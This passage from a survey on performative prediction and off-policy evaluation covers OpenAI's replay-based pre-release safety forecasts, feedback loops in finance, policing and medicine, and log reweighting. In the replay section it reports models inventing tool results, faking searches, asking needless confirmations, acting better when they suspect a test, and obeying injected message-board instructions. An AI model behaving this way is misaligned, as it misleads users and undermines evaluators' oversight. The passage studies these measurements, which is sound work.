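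*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, calls a test *static* if the model's response cannot influence later turns, and *interactive* if it can. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, but they can become less effective over time. For example, one set of fixed conversations tested whether models would stand by a correct answer when a user disputed it. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) reports that within a year this test found almost no failures in newer models, while methods that adapted their messages to the model's replies still found some.

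In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI (2026) describes interactive tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. A simulated user responds to what the model writes, and graders check every reply instead of only the last one. OpenAI says this can reveal problems that emerge only over long exchanges. It designed the simulated users to be difficult, so the failure rates don't measure how often ordinary users would encounter these problems.

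### Rerunning old conversations before a release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI estimates ordinary failure rates by replaying real traffic. The researchers sample conversations that users had with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model counts how often the new replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, the researchers grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5.

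When a new model is tested on recorded conversations, it responds to a conversation that a user had with an older model. Suppose the user asked the old model for a meal plan, got a vague answer and complained. The test can measure how well the new model responds to the complaint, but if the new model had given a better plan, the user might not have complained. The test also ends after one reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have reacted to that reply.

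The forecasts were still useful. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. When the frequency of a type of prohibited content changed by at least half between versions, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before.

For GPT-5.4, though, assuming that nothing would change from GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall as the replay. The replay was more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. Of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least half, it was more accurate in 8, but nobody knows in advance which categories those will be. The table shows some of the better and worse forecasts, as incidents per 100,000 replies.

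| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

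To find the source of such forecast errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release, which included its earlier replies and users' reactions to them. Any remaining gap between the replayed and real rates had to come from the replay software, such as tools that behaved differently. The difference between this replay and the original one showed how much the change in conversations mattered. The software caused most of the largest errors. With perfect software, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

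That factor is the closest thing here to a measure of the no-influence error. It also includes the effects of news, seasons and new users, so the model's own influence may have been smaller, unless these effects partly canceled it. The forecast for emotional reliance was off by a factor of 3, which is too large for changed conversations to explain fully, but they may well explain some of it, since reliance on a chatbot presumably builds up over many exchanges.

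Errors may well be larger elsewhere. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 behave similarly in many respects, and a model that differed more would probably change its conversations more. The conversations with GPT-5.4 also came from only two weeks in March 2026, too short a time to show habits that users develop over months. When the researchers replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments.

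Rare failures are a separate problem. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and some of these could be the most harmful.

### Agents that change what they read next

Replay is harder for an agent that uses tools, because its actions determine what the tools return. If a coding agent deletes a file, a later command to open the file should fail, even if it succeeded in the recorded conversation. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools. For GPT-6 Astra, this simulator could also run code in a reconstruction of the original workspace.

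OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6 percent of the replays, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which came from several models. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags on tasks where neither model showed such signs, so stated suspicion doesn't explain the improvement.

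Agents can also change each other's inputs. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra access to a simulated message board that already contained instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. Sol followed the instructions in 52 percent of samples and Astra in none. Because OpenAI wrote the messages in advance, the test measures whether an agent obeys messages it finds, but not what happens when agents answer each other and each new post changes what the others read.

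## What happens after deployment, when the policy's inputs begin to shift?

Once a policy is running, its influence starts to appear in new logs. When performance drops, people usually retrain the policy on recent data, and retrain it again when the new version also performs poorly. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out where this cycle leads in their 2020 paper *Performative Prediction*, which gave the field its name.

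### Stable and optimal policies

Suppose a fund buys θ units of an asset each day. Each unit returns z dollars, and holding θ units costs θ²/2, so the fund earns

θz − θ²/2.

For any fixed return z, the fund's best size is θ = z. But the fund's buying lowers the return to z = 10 − 0.4θ. Its logs don't show this effect because they were recorded when the fund bought nothing and z was 10. After training on these logs, the fund therefore chooses a size of 10 and predicts a profit of $50. When it buys 10 units, z falls to 6 and it earns $10. It then retrains on the new data and repeats the process.

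| Training data | z in the data | Size chosen | Predicted profit | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logs | 10 | 10 | $50.0 | $10.0 |
| After 1st deployment | 6 | 6 | $18.0 | $27.6 |
| After 2nd deployment | 7.6 | 7.6 | $28.9 | $24.0 |
| After 3rd deployment | 6.96 | 6.96 | $24.2 | $26.0 |
| In the long run | 7.14 | 7.14 | $25.5 | $25.5 |

The size settles near 7.14, where the predicted profit is exactly right and retraining changes nothing. But with the fund's influence included, profit is 10θ − 0.9θ², which peaks at $27.8 when the size is only 5.56. Retraining recovers only part of the lost profit because it treats the latest z as fixed, which leaves out how each extra unit lowers the return on all the others.

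The fund did better by accident after its first retraining, when it bought 6 units and earned $27.6. The next retraining made things worse. Even if the fund started at 5.56 units, it would see a z of 7.78, raise its size to 7.78 units hoping to earn $30.2, but earn only $23.3.

The general theory describes the environment's response with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data that appears after someone deploys the model θ. In the example, D(θ) always produces z = 10 − 0.4θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on data z (here, profit with a minus sign), the *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it brings about:

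PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. A *performatively stable* model has the lowest loss on the data its own deployment produces, when that data is held fixed. In the example, 5.56 is optimal and 7.14 is stable.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains why the optimum is harder to find than the stable point. The fund can check that 7.14 is stable by deploying it and retraining once. To know that 5.56 is optimal, the fund has to know how every other size would perform on the data it would itself produce if deployed.

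They also point out that the basic theory assumes the environment's reaction depends only on the current model, not on earlier ones. Real reactions often take time. If only half of the change in z arrived before the next retraining, the fund's first deployment would earn $30 instead of $10. The sizes would then fall smoothly toward 7.14, through 10, 8, 7.4 and 7.22. The slow response makes retraining steadier here, but it also makes the first result look much better than it should.

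### When does retraining settle?

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε is the most the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises around the best model, and the smoothness constant β is the most the slope of the loss can change per unit of change in the data or the model. After each retraining, the distance to the stable model is at most εβ/γ times what it was before. In the example, ε is 0.4 and both γ and β are 1, so εβ/γ is 0.4 and the condition holds. The distance from 7.14 shrinks by exactly this factor each round, from 2.86 to 1.14 and then 0.46.

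Suppose the fund's buying has three times the effect, so that z = 10 − 1.2θ, and the fund can't buy less than nothing. It buys 10 units, which pushes z down to −2, and loses $70. After retraining on that data, it buys nothing. The return recovers to 10, the fund buys 10 units again after the next retraining, and the cycle repeats forever. Retraining never reaches the stable size of 4.55. The original sensitivity of 0.4 would also be too high for retraining to settle if holding the asset cost a third as much, because the loss would be flatter and the fund would change its order three times as much for each change in z.

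Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining converges in more cases if it also uses data from earlier rounds. If the fund in the cycling example gives equal weight to every round so far, it buys 10, 4, 4.4 and then 4.48 units, approaching 4.55.

Even when retraining converges, the stable model may not be good. Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. For sizes up to 10, L is 10 and the bound is 8 units. The actual gap is 1.6, so the bound is loose here.

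The theory also assumes that small changes to a model have small effects, but this is often false when people act on a threshold. Suppose doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is at least 50 percent, treated patients always stay healthy, and untreated ones always fall ill. If the model predicts a 100 percent risk for everyone, nobody falls ill, so retraining lowers the prediction to zero. Then nobody gets treatment, everyone falls ill, and retraining raises the prediction back to 100 percent, and no prediction in between would be stable either.

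Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, avoid this problem by choosing at random between several models. In the medical example, a coin flip could decide between predictions of 49 and 50 percent. About half the patients would fall ill, and no single prediction would have been much more accurate on the combined results. This is a poor outcome for the patients, because a constant prediction of 50 percent, the performative optimum, would get everyone treated.

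Their method works for any distribution map if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), which it usually isn't for neural networks. The number of deployments grows roughly with the number of parameters times the logarithm of the desired accuracy. For 1,000 parameters and an error of 0.001, that is about 7,000 deployments, ignoring constants. Farina and Perdomo note that a large platform might deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. At that rate, 7,000 deployments would take more than a century. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can do much better at this level of accuracy.

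### Predictions that defeat or fulfill themselves

The fund's first prediction was *self-defeating*, because acting on it made it wrong. Such errors are easy to notice, and sometimes the goal is to prevent the predicted outcome. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospital models that flag patients likely to be readmitted. If a flag leads to a follow-up visit that keeps the patient out of the hospital, the model looks less accurate.

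A *self-fulfilling* prediction brings about the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The error is hard to notice because the new data agrees with the prediction.

Ignoring the agent's own influence can be costly even when results beat the prediction. Suppose a shop has the same profit formula as the fund, but fuller shelves attract customers, so that z = 10 + 0.4θ. The first model orders 10 units, predicts $50 and earns $90, which nobody is likely to investigate. Retraining settles at 16.7 units, where predictions are exactly right and the shop earns $139. The shop would earn the most, $250, by ordering 50 units, so retraining leaves its order too small, whereas it made the fund buy too much.

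Predictive policing programs use recorded crime to decide where to send patrols, but police record some crimes only because they are there to see them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) models this with an urn that contains one ball for each recorded crime in two districts. A ball drawn at random decides which district the next patrol goes to. If the patrol finds a crime, the urn gains another ball for that district. When patrols find crime 11 percent of the time in one district and 10 percent in the other, the first district eventually gets nearly all the patrols.

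The loop runs very slowly when the crime rates are this similar. If each district starts with 50 recorded crimes, the first district's share is only about 56 percent after 1,100 crimes on the model's average path, and it takes over five trillion to reach 91 percent. The loop is much faster if the police send every patrol to the district with more recorded crime. If the district with less actual crime starts one record ahead, the police will never visit the other district, so they will never collect the data that would correct the mistake. An accuracy check would not reveal the mistake, because patrols do find crime where the program sends them.

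Reports from residents weaken the loop but don't eliminate it. Ensign and colleagues propose ignoring some of the crimes that patrols find in heavily patrolled districts, so that the records reflect crime rates rather than patrol numbers. In the example, the shares would then settle at about 52 and 48 percent. They also simulated PredPol, a commercial policing program, with data from Oakland, but didn't study a live deployment.

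### A medical model that looks better as it does harm

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical clinic that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients. To reduce overtreatment, it decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live at least six more months. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors will die sooner. But fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiotherapy, so the clinic stops treating the patients who benefit most.

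Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing ones. Before the change, 80 of the first group and 50 of the second survive six months. Afterward, still 80 of the first group survive, but only 30 of the second. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. Although 20 more patients die, monitoring would show the AUC rising from 0.66 to 0.75, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

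Likewise, a model's AUC can fall because the model is helping patients. Suppose that 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks without a certain drug, and that a model leads doctors to give the drug to the high-risk group, halving their risk. The drug prevents 15 heart attacks, but the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that withdrew models whenever their AUC dropped would withdraw this one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the meaning of a change in AUC depends on whether doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and on whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. In numerical experiments, they found that a model can cause harm while its AUC rises, even without extreme treatment effects.

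At first, the clinic could detect the problem by checking the model's *calibration*, which is how well its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. The model predicts 50 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, but only 30 percent survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes, so it was useless for making decisions.

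The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain. The new model would predict 30 percent for these patients, and the clinic would still not treat them. The model would now be well calibrated, with an AUC of 0.75, and performatively stable, meaning that further retraining would not change it. The new logs would contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumors, so the clinic could not learn from them how such patients would do if treated.

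### When the outside world changes too

Data also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, treat the data in each round as a mixture. A share α comes from a source that the model can't affect, and the rest responds to the model. This relaxes the convergence condition to

ε < γ/((1 − α)β),

where α is the smallest outside share in any round. In the cycling example, suppose that half of the fund's returns come from a market it doesn't affect, where z stays at 10. Its average return is then 10 − 0.6θ, and retraining settles at 6.25 units.

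The outside share helps only if outside conditions are fairly steady. Retraining uses the last round's data, so if those conditions change unpredictably, each new model fits conditions that have already passed. Lee and Zrnic tested this in a credit-scoring simulation by adding up how much worse each retrained model did than the stable model for its round. Retraining did better with a larger outside share when the outside data stayed fixed, but when that data jumped at random, retraining did better the faster the outside share shrank.

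### What does retraining find when influence is strong?

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies models with a large influence on the outcomes they predict. His main example is a video platform that displays videos more prominently when it predicts that people will watch them for longer. The average watch time is

αf* + βf,

where f* is the video's quality, f is the platform's prediction, and α and β are the strengths of the two effects (α and β have different meanings here than in the convergence conditions). If β is above 1, plain retraining makes the predictions grow without limit. Hardt therefore adds a penalty δ on large predictions, which turns each retraining into

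new f = (αf* + βf)/(1 + δ).

This converges whenever β is positive and less than 1 + δ. The table shows two videos, with qualities of 3 and 1, where α is 1, β is 1.5 and δ is 2. At first, the platform greatly overrates the worse video.

| Retrainings | Prediction for the better video | Prediction for the worse video |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 1.58 |
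| Long run | 2.00 | 0.67 |

After three retrainings the better video is ahead, and in the long run the predictions have the same 3-to-1 ratio as the videos' quality. Without the penalty, the worse video would stay ahead forever. The predictions are still too low, since people would watch the videos for 6 and 2 minutes.

This is a more hopeful result than the simulations of algorithmic confounding, where retraining made users more and more alike. But it assumes that the platform influences every video equally. If β were 0.5 for the better video and 2.5 for the worse one, perhaps because the worse one had a more tempting thumbnail, the long-run predictions would be 1.2 and 2, and the ranking would be wrong. Hardt also assumes that the platform never stops showing a video. Convergence can be slow. When display accounts for 90 percent of the response and quality for 10 percent, a version of the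 method that rescales predictions after each round needs about 22 retrainings to reduce its error tenfold.

### Language models that learn from their own output

As language models write more of the text online, later models will learn partly from what earlier ones wrote. Hardt assumes that the distribution of human text stays fixed and that each new model learns the distribution of its training data perfectly. If a share λ of the data comes from the previous model and the rest is fresh human text, the new model's error is λ times the old one's. With 90 percent generated text, the error falls by a tenth each round and halves in about seven rounds, while with only generated text the model doesn't change.

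Real models learn from finite samples, so training on generated text can make them much worse instead of leaving them unchanged. If a phrase appears once in 1,000 sentences, a sample of 1,000 generated sentences has a 37 percent chance of missing it. A model that learned only from that sample might never produce the phrase again, and neither would its successors. Over many rounds, rare phrases disappear. This is part of what researchers call *model collapse*. Fresh human text prevents it by bringing the missing phrases back.

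Developers often keep old data instead of replacing it. In Hardt's model this slows learning, because errors in earlier generated text stay in the pool. If 10 percent of each round's new data is human text, halving the error eventually takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. But keeping old data also preserves rare phrases, an effect the theory omits because it assumes unlimited samples. The theory also assumes that human text itself doesn't change. If people start to write more like chatbots, new human text will also carry some of the chatbots' influence.

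### Learning from a sample that reacts

Companies often try a model on some of their users before releasing it to everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what companies can learn from such a trial when both the test users and the wider population react to the model's predictions. In the worst case, the test users' reactions make the predictions come true, but the wider population's reactions make them wrong. For example, a navigation app's advice might work for a few test drivers in San Francisco but fail once drivers across the whole Bay Area follow it.

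Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on the error after the launch. These limits depend on the sample size and on the share of people in the sample who changed their behavior because of the predictions. The company uses that share to estimate the share in the population. They find a trade-off between changing people's behavior and learning about it, which they illustrate with German employment records from 1975 to 2017 and an imagined agency that uses predictions to choose who gets job training. The limits become looser as the agency assigns more people to training, but retraining on a sample that has already reacted can sometimes tighten them.

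Designers can even correct for influence before deployment, but only with outside knowledge of how people will respond. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, consider an app that predicts whether roads will be busy. Suppose that a "busy" prediction halves the probability of heavy traffic, while a "clear" prediction causes heavy traffic in a fifth of the cases that would have been clear. For a road that would be busy 55 percent of the time without the app, "clear" is the better prediction. It would be right 36 percent of the time, while "busy" would be right only 27.5 percent of the time because it drives traffic away. The app should predict "busy" only for roads that would otherwise be busy more than about 62 percent of the time.

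Kirev and colleagues show that old logs are enough to learn such a rule if the designer knows the type and strength of the response. They extend this to cases where the designer knows them only approximately. If the response could be anything, learning the rule from old logs is impossible.

### How much has anyone measured?

Most of these results are theoretical. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on real credit data, as did Lee and Zrnic, but both teams used a formula to generate the applicants' reactions. The German records illustrate the size of a guarantee, not the effect of a live model. Hardt offers proofs but no experiments.

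There is better evidence that deployed systems change their own data. Traders have measured market impact on millions of real orders, and the Chinese video app's sleep campaign changed the app's recommendations for weeks. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from medicine, education and online search, and call the restrictions that earlier theory placed on a model's influence "patently false in practice". But none of this work follows a deployed model through repeated retraining to see whether it settles and how far from the optimum it ends up.

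Companies may already have some of the data needed to find out. Hardt shows that three successive models are enough to estimate a system's influence if the response is linear. The fund's first three sizes were 10, 6 and 7.6, so a change of −4 led to a change of +1.6. The ratio is −0.4, which equals the effect of each unit on the return. The fund can use this to calculate the stable size and, because it knows its own profit formula, the optimal size.

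This works only if nothing else changes in the meantime. If the return without the fund's influence had risen from 10 to 11 just before the last retraining, the third size would have been 8.6, and the fund would have estimated its influence as −0.65, an overestimate of more than 60 percent. The fund would get a more reliable estimate by varying its order size at random from day to day.

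## Can reweighting the logs correct for the agent's influence?

If the logged actions varied at random, an analyst can estimate how a new policy would have done by giving more weight to the actions it would take more often than the logging policy did. This method, called importance weighting, corrects for the logging policy's choices. It can account for the new policy's influence only if the log contains examples of that influence, and even then it may need an enormous amount of data.

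### Weighting each record

Suppose a service chose at random between two items, showing A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent. People clicked on A 10 percent of the times it was shown and on B 15 percent. The company wants to know how a policy that always shows B would do.

Of 1,000 showings in the log, about 800 are of A, with 80 clicks, and 200 are of B, with 30 clicks. The target policy never shows A, so those records get a weight of zero. It shows B five times as often as the logging policy did, so each record of B gets a weight of 5. The 30 clicks on B count as 150, which is a click rate of 15 percent over the 1,000 showings.

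In general, let μ(a|x) be the probability that the logging policy takes action a in situation x, and π(a|x) the same probability for the target policy. With n records and rewards r, the estimate is

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ|xᵢ)] rᵢ.

The estimate is right on average because the logging probability cancels. An action appears in the log with frequency μ(a|x), and multiplying by π(a|x)/μ(a|x) leaves π(a|x), which is how often the target policy would take it. For the two items, this gives 0.8 × 0 × 10% + 0.2 × 5 × 15% = 15%.

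Reweighting makes the estimate noisier. With 1,000 records, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points if the company had shown B to 1,000 people. Agarwal and Kakade (2019) show in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* that the variance grows roughly with the square of the weights.

The estimate also assumes that the action probabilities are correct. If the service believed it had shown B 25 percent of the time, it would use a weight of 4 and get 12 percent. Every action the target policy might take must also have had some chance of appearing in the log. If the two policies never agree in 5 percent of situations, an error of up to 5 percentage points can remain however long the log is.

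Reweighting the logs still assumes that the agent has no influence. What one user sees must not affect another user's clicks, and the situations must stay the same. Agarwal and Kakade point out that the estimate describes what would have happened if the target policy had been running when the log was made. It is a forecast only if nothing changes afterward, including anything the policy itself might change.

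A *doubly robust* estimate starts with a model's prediction and uses the weighted records only to correct its errors. If the model predicts a click rate of 12 percent for B, and logged users clicked on B 3 points more often than that, the estimate is again 15 percent. The estimate is right on average if either the model or the action probabilities are right, and a good model reduces the noise because the weights multiply only its errors. In *Meta Off-Policy Estimation*, Jeunen (2025) notes that this improvement isn't guaranteed in practice, and combines several estimates into one. On data from the online shop ZOZOTOWN, the combined estimate had a confidence interval 47 percent as wide as that of the most precise single method. But all of these methods estimate the click rate under the conditions of the log.

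### A test on a search engine

Bottou, Peters and colleagues tried importance weighting on the ad system of Microsoft's search engine Bing (*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, 2012). An ad appears above the search results only if its score exceeds a minimum, called a reserve. For each page, the researchers multiplied the reserves by a random number, which was between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95 percent of cases. They recorded 22 million pages over five weeks.

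To estimate the effect of lower reserves, they gave more weight to pages that happened to have low ones. They then compared the estimates with a separate set of pages on which they had cut the reserves by about 18 percent. The measured numbers of ads, clicks and dollars per page closely matched the estimates. The randomization slightly increased the number of ads above the results, with no significant change in clicks or revenue.

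This is good evidence that the weighting works, but it doesn't test for influence on users. Bottou and colleagues randomized each page view separately, so someone who made ten searches could get a different reserve each time, and few people would have experienced a lasting change. If months of extra ads would teach people to ignore ads, neither the log nor the comparison pages would show it.

The researchers chose this design deliberately. They call the premise the *isolation assumption* and ask what would have happened "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". They also recommend tracking other measures, such as human ratings of ad relevance, because a system can easily raise revenue for a while by annoying its users.

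Analysts can handle extreme weights by dropping the records that carry them and calculating how much the omission could change the estimate. If the remaining weights average 0.95 instead of 1, the estimate leaves out 5 percent of the target policy's behavior, so the true click rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the estimate. When this gap causes most of the uncertainty, collecting more of the same data is unlikely to help much, and the company should randomize over a wider range.

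### When repetition changes the response

Suppose people get tired of B when they see nothing else, and its click rate falls to 8 percent. The estimate of 15 percent was right for one more showing of B, but not for a policy of always showing it. The old mix of A and B had a click rate of 11 percent, so the switch lowers the rate by 3 points instead of raising it by the expected 4.

If the log keeps each user's showings in order, the analyst can weight whole sequences instead of single showings. A sequence's weight is the product of the weights of its actions. Five showings of B in a row have a weight of 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125, and any sequence that includes A has a weight of zero. If people's interest drops by the fifth showing of B, the drop will appear in the all-B sequences and therefore in the estimate.

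However, only one sequence in 3,125 consists of five Bs. A log of 10,000 sequences would have about three, with a 4 percent chance of having none. Estimating the click rate on the fifth showing with a standard error of 1.5 points would take about a million sequences. If people got tired only after 20 showings, the service would need about 95 trillion sequences to expect one run of 20 Bs.

Rawat lists the conditions for weighting sequences, which are the conditions for single records applied at every step. At each step, the logging policy must have had some chance of taking any action the target policy might take, and its choice must not have depended on anything relevant that the log leaves out.

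A target policy that resembles the logging policy needs much less data, but the amount still grows quickly with the length of the sequences. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) measures this growth by the average squared weight, which roughly indicates how many times more data the method needs. When the steps are independent, the value for a sequence is the one-step value raised to the power of the number of steps. If the target policy shows B 30 percent of the time and the logging policy showed it 20 percent of the time, the one-step value is 1.06. The value for the whole sequence is then about 1.4 after 5 showings, 21 after 50 and 430 after 100.

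A better estimator can't always avoid this problem. Jajoo (2026) proves this in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, using an agent that moves along one of two corridors that look identical. The final reward depends on which corridor the agent is in. At each step, the agent can continue or go through a gate that puts it in a known corridor. The target policy always continues, and the unknown is which corridor the agent enters if it continues at the first step. A logged run helps identify that corridor only if the agent never went through a gate.

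The logging policy takes each action at least a sixth of the time, so each action on its own is well covered. Yet for a 90 percent chance of evaluating the target policy correctly, even the best possible method needs 43 logged runs when each run has 4 steps, and 143,982 when each has 24. If the target policy itself collects the data, seven runs are enough at any length. Jajoo designed this as a worst case, but a recommender could face a similar problem. If showing A once restores people's interest in B, only showing B many times in a row will reveal how tired of it they can get.

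### Influence on a scale that was never logged

Suppose 1,000 drivers use the navigation app, and it sends each of them to road A with a probability of 5 percent, independently of the others. About 50 go there each morning, and the trip takes about 21 minutes. The target policy would send all 1,000, and the trip would then take 40 minutes. If the analyst scores one driver at a time, each logged trip on road A gets a weight of 20, but the estimate is still 21 minutes. Weighting changes how much each recorded trip counts, but it can't produce an average of 40 minutes when none of the recorded trips took nearly that long.

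The analyst could instead treat a whole morning as one action and look for mornings when all 1,000 drivers went to road A. Under the logging policy, such a morning has a probability of about 1 in 10^1,301. Every action had some chance of appearing in the log, but in practice the log will never contain the record that the method requires.

The analyst could still use the delay per car measured on ordinary mornings to estimate the delay with 1,000 cars, but that estimate would come from a model of the road instead of from reweighting the logs.

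*Rank Without an Oracle* (2026) proves that some such questions cannot be answered from the log. It describes two three-player games in which each player chooses between two actions. In the log, the first player never takes one of the actions. That action would give the player an average reward of 0.50 in one game and 0.55 in the other, where the reward is higher when the second player also acts. Both games produce identical logs, so no test based on the log can reliably do better than a coin flip at identifying the game.

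When actions are missing from the log, an analyst can still report a range. If the log has no record of 10 percent of the target policy's actions, and each outcome is either a click or no click, the range is 10 percentage points wide. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) calculates such ranges for changes to a policy that selects software tools. Comparing two policies can be easier than evaluating either one, because the unknown outcomes cancel wherever both policies choose the same tool. But a conservative version of the method couldn't certify an improvement in any of 15 runs on public data. For road A, a range would be of little use without an upper limit on trip time.

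Data from elsewhere may fill some gaps. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) warns that existing methods fail badly when the logging policy always makes the same choice in the same situation. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses logs from other domains, such as other countries or hospitals, to address this case and the case of entirely new actions. A city where the app already sends 1,000 cars down one road could likewise provide useful evidence, if its roads respond similarly.

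### Learning how actions change later results

Some influence builds up over a single long history, as when the robot wears out its motors by running. Reweighting that whole history as one sequence would not work, so Chandak and colleagues' method, OPEN, divides it into episodes, such as days, and estimates how each one affects the next.

Suppose the robot ran on a random 20 percent of days, each run lowered all later rewards by 5 percent, and the target policy always runs. OPEN would work as follows:

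1. Use importance weighting to estimate what the target policy would have earned on each logged day. The result is a noisy series that falls by an average of 1 percent a day.
2. Correct the trend, which comes from a robot that seldom ran. OPEN weights each day's estimate a second time, by the actions of the day before, so that only changes that follow a run count. These are declines of 5 percent.
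3. Reduce the noise. Errors in the daily estimates would make one day's performance look less closely linked to the next than it really is. OPEN therefore predicts each day's value from earlier days and uses the prediction in place of the noisy estimate.
4. Fit a rule that predicts tomorrow's performance from today's, and apply it repeatedly to forecast the future.

The second weighting makes a large difference. After 20 days, the robot would earn 82 percent of its original reward if the decline were 1 percent a day, but only 36 percent if it were 5 percent a day.

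Besides a fixed rule of change, OPEN assumes that recent performance is enough to predict what comes next. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a motor that wears out with no visible effect on its performance until it suddenly breaks.

They tested OPEN in four simulations: the robot, a car whose engine wears out, an air ambulance service that slows down with use, and a diabetes patient whose body changes for outside reasons. In each, they logged 2,000 episodes and predicted the next 200. OPEN usually had smaller errors than both a method that ignored change and one that attributed all change to outside causes. But its estimates could be very noisy when conditions changed quickly.

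The tests were also easier for OPEN than most real logs would be. In three of the four simulations, the logging policy was an even mix of the target policy and random actions, so no single action could have a weight above 2. OPEN also gives no confidence intervals, and Chandak and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to use it as it is where safety is critical. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) criticizes estimating past performance and then forecasting from it, and finds limitations in both stages.

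### Predicting how advertisers would respond

OPEN learns about influence from the log, but economic theory can sometimes predict a response that the log doesn't show. If Bing changes its rules, advertisers will probably change their bids. Bottou and colleagues propose a way to predict the new bids for small changes. They assume that each advertiser has already found the bid that maximizes the value of its clicks minus their cost. At that bid, one more click costs about as much as it is worth. If a slightly higher bid would bring 10 more clicks and cost $20 more, a click must be worth about $2 to the advertiser.

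Bing can estimate these numbers by experiment. It ranks ads by the bid times the estimated probability of a click, so it can multiply its own estimate by a random number and show the same ads it would have shown if the bid had changed. It can't randomly raise the bids themselves, because advertisers expect to pay according to the bids they entered. Once Bing knows what clicks are worth to each advertiser, it can calculate how advertisers would adjust their bids after a small change in the rules, and add the effect of the new bids to the direct effect of the change. For example, a change that would bring in $100 more at current bids might lose $30 overall if advertisers responded by bidding less.

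The method can't estimate the value of a click for advertisers whose ads rarely appear, and it leaves out those who might start bidding after the change. It also covers only small changes around a stable market. Bottou and colleagues hoped to add users' responses in the same way, but wrote that they had not yet fully done so.

### Designing a better log

A company that plans to use importance weighting can choose its logging policy to suit. Douglas and colleagues simulated a service with 10,000 items and a target policy that chose evenly among the ten best. Logging with a policy that showed all items equally often took 100,000 records to match the accuracy of 1,000 records from a policy that showed only the ten items with the highest predicted rewards. But such a narrow log has no information about any good item that the predictions missed.

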